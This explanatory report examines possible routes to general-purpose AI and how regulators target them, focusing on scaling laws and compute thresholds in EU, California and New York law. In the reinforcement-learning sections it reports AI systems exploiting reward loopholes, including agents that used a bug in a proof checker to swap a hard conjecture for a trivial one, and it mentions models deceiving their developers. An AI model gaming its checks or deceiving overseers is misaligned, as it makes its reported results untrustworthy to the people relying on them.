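# Pathways to general-purpose AI and where regulation should focus

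## What is general-purpose AI, and why does its origin matter to regulators?

General-purpose AI is software that can do many different kinds of task, whereas older AI programs did one. The same program can translate a letter, find a bug in code and explain a tax form. In law, the term covers products already on sale. Most writing about how advanced AI might come about uses it more loosely, to mean a machine that matches people across most mental work, which is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

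The legal definition comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI statute. *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of other products. *Recital 99* gives large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, as the typical example. A general-purpose AI *system* is a product built on such a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

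The legal definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A laboratory's most capable model can therefore fall outside the definition for as long as the laboratory uses it only for such work.

AGI is a higher bar than general-purpose AI. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term for a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already outperform people at many tasks but lack that breadth, so they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at much of what it does. They reserve the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a more capable system, one that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

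The protein-structure program AlphaFold shows how much the two senses differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many problems about molecules. Genewein and colleagues treat an earlier version of AlphaFold as a standard example of a system that is superhuman in only one domain and therefore not generally intelligent.

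AGI is also a poor term to use in a statute. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, doubted that anyone could define AGI's generality precisely enough for law, and suggested that lawmakers instead name narrower abilities that might lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance.

From here on, "general-purpose AI" is meant broadly and includes systems in use today, while "AGI" means human-level AI. The routes discussed here lead to AGI, but the rules mostly apply to models and companies that exist now, because legislators have been able to describe those. A third term, "frontier AI", falls between the two. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses it to avoid confusion with the EU's vocabulary, and defines it as highly capable general models that could threaten public safety. A frontier developer is a company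 that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day.

### How developers make and run a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. The developer's software sets the weights during training, rather than a person writing them by hand. It gives the model some text, has it predict the next word or part of a word, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The result is a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy perfectly.

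Training has two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad abilities; it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

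An AI system's abilities depend partly on how the model is run after training and what software surrounds it. Running a trained model is called inference. The same model often gives better answers when the operator allows more computation per question. "Reasoning" models use more computation because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also connect models to software that supplies memory, a web browser and other tools, which turns a model that answers questions into an agent that carries out tasks.

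A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU AI Act defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations per second. If a developer uses 10,000 chips that each run at 10^15 FLOP/s, the cluster's speed is 10^19 FLOP/s. Keeping the chips fully busy for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, brings the training total to about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousand of the same chips would reach that total in 1,000 days.

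Limits on training concern the total number of operations, while limits on chips usually concern the number of operations per second. Specialists also confuse the two. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues for regulating companies instead of models, describes one bill's threshold for total training compute as "floating point operations per second".

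Once a model exists, the developer decides who can access it and how. In a closed release, the company keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send their questions through a website or a programming interface. In an open-weight release, it publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. A company can also use a model internally without releasing it, and outsiders know very little about these models.

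### The routes

Six routes recur in debates about where AGI, or something equally dangerous, might come from:

- Scaling: developers go on doing what they do now, with more chips, more data and larger models.
- Automated research: AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, so that each generation helps to build the next.
- Brain emulation: scientists map a brain's neurons and the connections between them, then reproduce their workings in software.
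- A new learning method: somebody finds a way for machines to learn from far less data or computation than they need today.
- Many systems together: each stays limited, but a large number of them, dividing the work and passing on results, can do what none could do alone.
- Open release: a developer publishes the weights of a model that is unsafe, or that others can make unsafe.

Genewein and colleagues discuss four of these routes, which they call scaling, paradigm shift, multi-agent collectives and recursive improvement. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists the same four and presents them as the ones the literature converges on. Both works cover routes from AGI to more capable systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence about routes to AGI itself, although Genewein and colleagues think that growth in computation may push systems both to AGI and beyond it. Neither list includes brain emulation.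 The routes can also occur together. For example, automated researchers might find the new learning method, and a regulator who had prepared for only one of these two routes would then face both at once.

Five of the six pathways are techniques for building a capable system. Open release publishes the weights of a system that one of those techniques has already produced. Regulators should still consider it, because it can put a dangerous system in the hands of people who could never have built it, and because anyone can use a published model as a head start on building the next one.

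### Four questions about a route

An AI system's origin can matter to regulators even when another system can do the same things, partly for technical reasons. Schuett expects the technique behind AGI to influence both its risks and the available remedies. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system by reward, and such systems sometimes find loopholes that earn the reward without doing the intended task. Schuett still advises against basing a rule on one technique alone, since nobody knows which technique will produce AGI.

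The route to general-purpose AI matters to regulators mainly because it affects what they should regulate and which agencies should do it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and perhaps licences for frontier developers, on the stated assumption that highly capable models will continue to require large amounts of resources. They wrote that if millions of actors could build such models instead of a handful, the best approach might change a great deal. More of the effort might then have to go into regulating use and protecting people from dangerous uses that nobody can stop.

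Four questions bring out the facts of this sort:

1. Who would take the route? A rule for ten companies can be detailed and intrusive. A rule for every graduate student with a computer cannot.
2. Which inputs can outsiders see? Regulators can count chips and buildings. They can't count ideas.
3. When is the last moment to intervene? After it, a rule can only punish or repair.
4. Can anyone undo the result? If not, everything depends on acting before that moment.

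A billion-dollar training run is very convenient for a regulator. Few organisations can pay for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier in 2025 at five to ten, few enough for a government to contact each one. The main inputs are also bulky, since tens of thousands of chips need suppliers, buildings and a great deal of electricity. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the direct link between training compute and physical hardware as one advantage of compute-based definitions. Much else is out of sight, including the training data, the algorithms, internal test results and what the company's own staff do with the model before release.

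The latest point at which a regulator can act depends on which harm it wants to prevent. It has until release to address misuse by customers, but that is too late for theft of the weights or a model that deceives its own developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties, if any arise, to emerge during training. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to tell before training starts whether the rules will cover a planned model. The drawback is that this pushes the legal definition towards things known in advance, such as the amount of computation, and away from what the finished model can do.

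Whether anyone can undo the result depends almost entirely on how the model is released. A company that keeps the weights can add filters, retrain the model or switch it off. Once the weights are public, copies stay wherever people have saved them. European lawmakers accounted for this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and, among other things, restricts AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Providers that keep control through a platform or web interface may have to track misuse of the system, and what counts as a reasonable correction depends on the release strategy. The regulation gives open-source release as its example.

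Even a closed release does not fully contain a model's capabilities. Other developers can train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Withdrawing the original model does not remove the models trained to imitate it.

### What a rule can attach to

The answers point towards a regulatory target, meaning the thing to which a rule attaches. There are six main candidates.

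| Target | What the rule governs |
|---|---|
| Computation | Chips, data centres, or the amount of computation that goes into training |
| Model | A trained model with certain properties, such as dangerous abilities |
| Developer | A company above a certain size or level of spending, and all its relevant work |
| Research | A kind of work, such as experiments in which AI systems design their successors |
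| Release | The step at which a model leaves the company, above all the publication of weights |
| Use | What somebody does with a system, such as police searching a crowd for faces |

The boundaries are loose. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, treat training compute as a property of the model, which merges the first two rows. It also helps to distinguish what triggers a rule from what the rule requires. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, used training compute as the trigger, but it would have required the developer to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

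A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation given its purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases it should cover. Schuett takes both definitions from the general literature on regulation and shows that a single rule can fail both ways at once. For example, a law that regulated all reinforcement learning because of the loophole problem would cover programs that play board games but miss hiring software that learned to discriminate by a different method. Schuett's remedy is to combine elements into a narrower rule, such as one that covers facial recognition only when law enforcement uses it and it is based on a particular technique.

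Regulating AI by its use works well for facial recognition and much less well for a system designed to have no particular application. The Tech Policy Press article *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* still argues for regulating use, because a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one, and a rule based on computation will miss the small model. This is a fair objection if the rule is meant to prevent harm from AI in general. It is weaker against a rule meant to catch the few models that might help somebody build a weapon, because whether a rule covers too much or too little depends on its purpose.

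Anderljung and colleagues accept that any definition of frontier AI will probably be over-inclusive, because people can tell so little about a model before training it. They would add clear exemptions for models with no reasonable probability of being dangerous. How much over-inclusion to accept depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do if the definition missed it. If the company can still withdraw the model, a regulator can tolerate a miss and correct the rule afterwards. Once the weights are published, the model can't be withdrawn, so correcting the rule would protect people only from later models.

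## How far can scaling up ordinary development go?

Scaling is the route leading developers already follow. They train a larger model on more data with more chips, sell access to it, and put the revenue and new investment into training the next one. This needs the returns on extra computation to hold up and the supply of money, electricity and data to keep growing, but it doesn't need any single breakthrough.

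### What the scaling laws predict

Developers' confidence in this route goes back to a regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word in text it has not seen. As they increased the model's size, its training data or the computation, the loss fell along a smooth curve known as a power law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind wrote the relationship like this:

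L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, so lower is better.
- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because human writing is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. N is the number of parameters, nearly all of them weights.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited data. D is the number of words, or parts of words, in the training text.

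Researchers estimate E, A, B and the two exponents by training many models and fitting the curve to the results. Hoffmann's team found exponents of roughly 0.3. At 0.3, a developer has to multiply the number of parameters by ten to halve the second term, and the amount of data by ten to halve the third. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so halving both terms takes about 100 times as much compute, and halving them again takes another factor of 100.

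The formula also shows why a developer can't rely on enlarging the model alone, since a larger N doesn't reduce the data term. Kaplan's team had advised using most of any extra computation to make models larger. Hoffmann's team found that size and data should grow together, and trained Chinchilla to test this. With 70 billion parameters, it outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher for about the same training compute, because it was trained on more than four times as much text.

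With a curve like this, a company can train small models to estimate the loss of a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars before paying for it. Genewein and colleagues judge that such extrapolations have worked remarkably well for larger models of the same family, though simple scaling laws have broken down in other settings.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model can do a useful task, which may need many correct steps in a row. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 82% of the time. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new skill, and some apparent jumps in AI ability may come from the way researchers score their tests. A company can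 predict its next model's loss quite precisely and still not know whether the model will be able to break into a computer network.

### Ten times a year

If progress depends on computation, it matters how fast computation is growing. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends to estimate the growth of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

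| Factor | Growth per year | How long the trend has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: computation per dollar | 1.5 times | About six decades |
| Investment: spending on computing hardware | 2.5 times | About a decade |
| Algorithms: less computation needed for the same result | 3 times | About a decade |

Multiplying the factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. The first two factors alone give 3.75, close to the fourfold annual growth that researchers have measured in the computation used for the largest training runs.

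The hardware figure is the safest of the three because the trend is so old. Investment depends on decisions by companies and their backers, and it can't grow this fast for very long. If a developer spent $500 million on computation for a model this year and multiplied that by 2.5 every year, it would be spending about $49 billion after five years and $4.8 trillion after ten. The algorithm figure is hard to measure because the leading companies don't publish their methods. The estimate of 3 comes partly from image recognition, where researchers can track how much computation it takes to match a well-known 2012 program. A newer estimate, which covers many tests of modern models, is 6.

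These uncertainties compound, so a range of reasonable assumptions gives five-year forecasts of effective compute that differ by a factor of about 3,000. If investment stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold in five years. If it grew tenfold a year, the five-year increase would be 100,000-fold. With the higher estimate for algorithms, it would be almost 6 million-fold.

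Genewein and colleagues place their figure at the low end of published estimates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute to slow. Both are forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years, so they are not generally pessimistic about the pace of AI.

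Even if we could forecast effective compute perfectly, we would not know how much ability it would produce. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, tenfold annual growth in computation produces linear progress. If ability rises in proportion to computation, the same growth produces exponential progress. Genewein and colleagues think the true relationship could lie anywhere between these two.

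### What could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues discuss four pathways, and scaling is the only one for which forecasters can fit a model to past data. They regard paradigm shifts as nearly impossible to predict and the behaviour of large groups of agents as poorly understood. They regard recursive improvement, their name for automated research, as an unprecedented process that could accelerate explosively or fizzle out.

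The shortage of data has had the most public attention. Models have been growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on, and one estimate is that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Developers can have models write more text, but a model that trains naively on its own output stops improving and can get worse. To avoid this, developers can spend extra computation on improving or checking the output and train only on the best of it, or they can let the model learn from simulations. If these methods work well enough, developers can make up for the shortage by using more chips to produce data.

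Continued scaling needs chips, power stations, building sites and rare earths, and AI products have to earn enough to justify the cost. As models grow, chips in the data centre also spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so doubling the number of chips less than doubles the useful computation.

Research also gets harder as a field matures. By one estimate, improving computer chips at the historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The algorithm factor of 3 might shrink for the same reason, unless AI systems take over enough of the research to compensate.

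Genewein and colleagues also list governments as a friction. An accident or public backlash could lead to limits on AI's growth, although they expect economic and military competition between countries to push against such limits. They leave open how much each friction will matter. But based on their figures, money looks like the tightest constraint, because growth in investment would be limited by the size of the world economy within about a decade, while developers already have partial solutions to the data shortage.

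### From bigger models to more practice and longer reasoning

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 concern pre-training. For several years, developers generally built better models by making pre-training runs bigger. By mid-2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training had begun to use as much computation as pre-training, or even more.

Much of that computation goes into reinforcement learning. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts and the program marks them. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the sorts of steps that led to correct answers more likely. This doesn't require human examples of good answers, so developers can continue after the supply of good text has run out.

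Developers also use more computation at inference, by letting the model reason for longer or try several approaches and pick the best. Genewein and colleagues find that the gains from this level off fairly soon in today's models. But developers can train the next model on the improved answers, so that it produces at the first attempt what the old one found only after a long search. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by repeating this process.

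Reinforcement learning works best where answers can be checked easily and reliably, as in mathematics and programming. It's much less clear how to grade a business strategy or a legal argument. Loopholes in the checks also remain a problem. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents were proving conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking software that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied it.

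In *Grounded Scaling*, Liang Ding and Xintong Wang of the Chinese company Alibaba think that a shortage of reliable outside signals limits agents more than a shortage of computation does. They consider an agent that buys goods online in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time. If each step works 80% of the time, that falls to 26%. They focus on failures that come from websites, such as an out-of-date stock list, which a larger model would not remove. Their calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and the agent never retries. Real agents do retry, so the figures are too low for tasks where mistakes are easy to notice and correct, though they may be about right for a mistake such as paying the wrong supplier.

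### How the forecasts turned out

The events of 2026 are good evidence that this broader kind of scaling still works. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as things they predicted for the next six months generally took six to eighteen months.

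| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by the time people need | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
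| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, but Todd's forecasts for both tests were still too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. It did, and one reason the forecasts were too low is that they often fell between the old trend and the new one. The four drivers of progress that Todd identified in 2025 also kept contributing: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more computation at inference, and the software that turns models into agents.

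*AI 2027* was an exception because it forecast faster progress than has occurred, though it was an extreme scenario when it came out. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

The biggest surprise was research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI produced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence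 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) covers a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%.

Within weeks, AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, confirmed both proofs. Genewein and colleagues also point to long practical projects, including one in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

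Mathematics is close to an ideal subject for reinforcement learning, so success there doesn't guarantee success at running a hospital. But these problems had no known answers, so the results are evidence against the common view that models only recombine answers people have already written down. Todd had expected a wider gap between hard test questions and original work. Still, Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model whose training text stopped before Newton would reason its way to general relativity. The 2026 results mostly involve solving problems that mathematicians had already stated, which is different from inventing the concepts needed to state them.

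### Why many researchers doubted that scaling was enough

Many AI researchers did not expect scaling up ordinary development to lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted a survey for its report on the future of the field, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

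The question covered all current approaches, but press reports tied the result to language models. Fortune (2025) presented it as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that simply scaling up large language models would not lead to human-level AI. The Decoder also described it as scepticism about language models. The question asked only about scaling up current approaches, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon by some other means.

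The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. They could choose which topics to answer, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475. Only 31% answered on AI with a physical body, for example. The accompanying panel of 24 researchers gave reasons for doubt. They thought current systems were poor at long-term planning, couldn't go on learning after training, and lacked the kind of memory people have for events.

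*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey from the same period, reported a similar result, with just 27% of participants agreeing that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. Responses differed considerably between groups of experts. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, while academics and engineers both averaged below 2.5.

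Expert opinion has also moved quickly. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for even odds of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a 2023 survey, the median date was 2047. Respondents may be unusually optimistic about their own field, and none of them has a track record at predicting AGI.

Developments since 2025 partly support the AAAI majority. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work for a company trying to build AGI, still report broad agreement that today's methods are insufficient to reach it. Models still can't learn continually as people do, and they remain unreliable at making decisions in changing situations. Many of the people building these systems agree with the sceptics that scaling alone won't be enough.

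Progress continued after the survey, as developers added what was missing through reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning, without starting again. Genewein and colleagues think the current paradigm may evolve fairly smoothly into AGI through more additions of this kind, although they don't rule out a problem that needs something entirely new. If such additions count as ordinary development, scaling looks considerably more promising as a route to AGI now than it did to most researchers in early 2025. AGI by this route within a decade is a serious possibility, but the 2026 evidence doesn't settle whether it will happen.

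### Rapid progress and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different kind of doubt in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. They expect it to matter a great deal, but over decades.

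The argument in Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* is mostly about what happens after a model exists. It separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Diffusion is the slow part, in which people adopt the product and change how they work. A company may have to reorganise a department or satisfy a regulator before a more capable model makes any difference to its output.

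So far the economy has behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI's abilities, agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. The two views are compatible because Todd was mainly assessing what models can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly predicting how models will be used in the economy.

Kapoor and Narayanan are also careful about what counts as evidence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they were puzzled that people had warmed to their thesis after a disappointing release of GPT-5, since a single product should not change anyone's view of AI's whole trajectory. They and three co-authors were similarly cautious about a success in May 2026, when Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They pointed out that the prompt ran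 to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents could have found examples online. They still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

Slow diffusion is less reassuring about misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning stronger defences across society, such as better protection against cyberattacks. A regulator who accepts their account of the economy therefore has more time to deal with job losses than with a model that can find security flaws.

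### What a regulator can see, and for how long

Scaling is easier to regulate than most of the other routes because it involves bulky inputs, few companies and even fewer suppliers. In *Compounding Intelligence*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Qureshi (2024) put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design and software at 80%. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of the chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. These figures are more than two years old, but they show how few firms a government would need to deal with to learn where large amounts of computing power were going.

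Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this gives governments much control. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could work, at least somewhat, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no similar physical bottleneck in AI, since the core techniques are well known and a rival country can match the leading models within months.

Almost no one can afford the computation needed to train the newest model, but the cost of matching an existing model falls every year. On Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and algorithms, it falls by a factor of 4.5 a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $540,000 in five years. Qureshi expected that a graduate student with an ordinary university computing cluster would eventually be able to train human-level AI, while only the largest companies could afford to train the most advanced models.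 A regulator watching the big companies will therefore see a dangerous ability when it first appears and can use the next few years to prepare for its spread, but can't expect to confine the ability to those companies.

The move away from pre-training makes it harder for outsiders to track how developers use computing power. They can see a data centre and measure its electricity use, but it is much harder to tell whether its chips are being used to pre-train a new model, run reinforcement learning on an old one, or answer customers' questions. A model can also become more capable without any new data centres, which matters for any rule that counts training compute.

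A government can see large data centres coming, but it can't tell from their size what the next model will be able to do. The top score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. A ministry that had planned around Todd's forecast, which was more optimistic than most, would have expected that level around 2030.

Regulators can compensate by checking models more often. Anderljung and colleagues suggested standards for frontier developers that included a risk assessment before training and a rule against large jumps in ability from one generation to the next. Scaling makes such a rule practical, because the developer chooses how much computation to add and can stop partway to test the model. The testers need to be in place beforehand, because nine months is not long for a government to hire specialists and negotiate access to a company's unreleased models.

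## Can regulators find the most capable systems by counting computation?

The European Union, California and New York all use a compute threshold to decide which AI models deserve close attention. A developer whose model takes more than a set amount of computation to train has extra legal duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. This method finds the most capable systems only if they are also the ones that took the most computation to train. That was a fair assumption when governments first set these thresholds in 2023, but it was much weaker by the end of 2026.

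### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Nobody can test a model before it exists. But a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it, because it has to reserve the chips. For an ordinary language model, the estimate needs only two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.

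The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Suppose a model has 100 billion (10^11) parameters and is trained on 17 trillion (1.7 × 10^13) tokens of text. Training it takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold of 10^25. That amount of text is realistic, since *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the figure for leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. At full speed, a cluster of 10,000 chips, each running at 10^15 FLOP/s, could finish this run in about 12 days and would reach the American threshold of 10^26 in about 116 days.

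The rule of thumb needs care with newer designs. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of parameters in use, so a model with a trillion parameters can take no more computation to train than one with 100 billion. Reinforcement learning is harder to account for, because lawmakers have to decide whether the computation used for a model's practice attempts counts as training.

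Lawmakers also liked training compute because it correlated with capability. Caputo argues that when developers improved their models mainly through larger pre-training runs, regulators could track chips and energy to see which companies were near the frontier. They could also use scaling laws to estimate how big an advance the next model would be.

A high threshold also spares small developers. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its full speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and a run of 10^26 about $140 million. A university group that adapts an existing model spends far less than either, and can tell without a lawyer that the law doesn't apply to it.

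Testing models directly for dangerous abilities would fit the law's purpose better than counting computation. But the results depend on the testers' skill, and someone still has to choose which of the many thousands of models to test. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler therefore defend compute as a first filter. They argue that regulators should use a compute threshold to select models for closer examination, then use the findings to decide what developers have to do.

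### The figures in law

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later bills kept its main threshold, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

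The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware against intruders.

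A provider whose model is above the line can argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. It can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the presumption at 10^25 as in force in September.

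The EU also uses a second, lower threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set this indicative threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. Models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP have lighter duties, mainly about documentation and copyright.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law also covers companies that have started a training run of that size, which would be impossible if it relied on the finished model's abilities. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Larger companies, as measured by revenue, have further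 duties.

New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's legislators knew that the figure might become outdated. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and could need further legislation. From 2027, a state department must report every year on whether to update the thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but it can only advise, so changing the figure requires another bill.

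### How a threshold ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, while the number in the statute stays where it is. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = log 10 / log g

At either rate of algorithmic progress estimated earlier, threefold or sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would soon require less computation than the American threshold, and then less than the European one.

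| Algorithmic progress | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2.1 years | 4 × 10^23 |
| 6 times a year | 1.3 years | 1.3 × 10^22 |

California's first yearly review could therefore come out after the 10^26 threshold has already become much less useful. The Commission can act without a new law, which suits this pace better, but it still has to notice the problem and choose a new number.

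A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time, because cheaper chips and larger budgets let more of them afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Most of these companies will be well behind the leaders, so a regulator who wants to supervise only the frontier would have to raise the threshold.

Whether a computation threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is for. If the worry is one particular ability, such as giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, because the ability is just as dangerous in a model trained with less computation. If the worry is that the newest models will have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise as those models use more computation, because people will have had time to study older abilities and build defences against them. A single threshold can't serve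 both purposes for long, and much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from people who have different purposes in mind.

### Is compute a good guide to risk?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data, better training methods and more computation at inference can make a model more capable without a larger training run.

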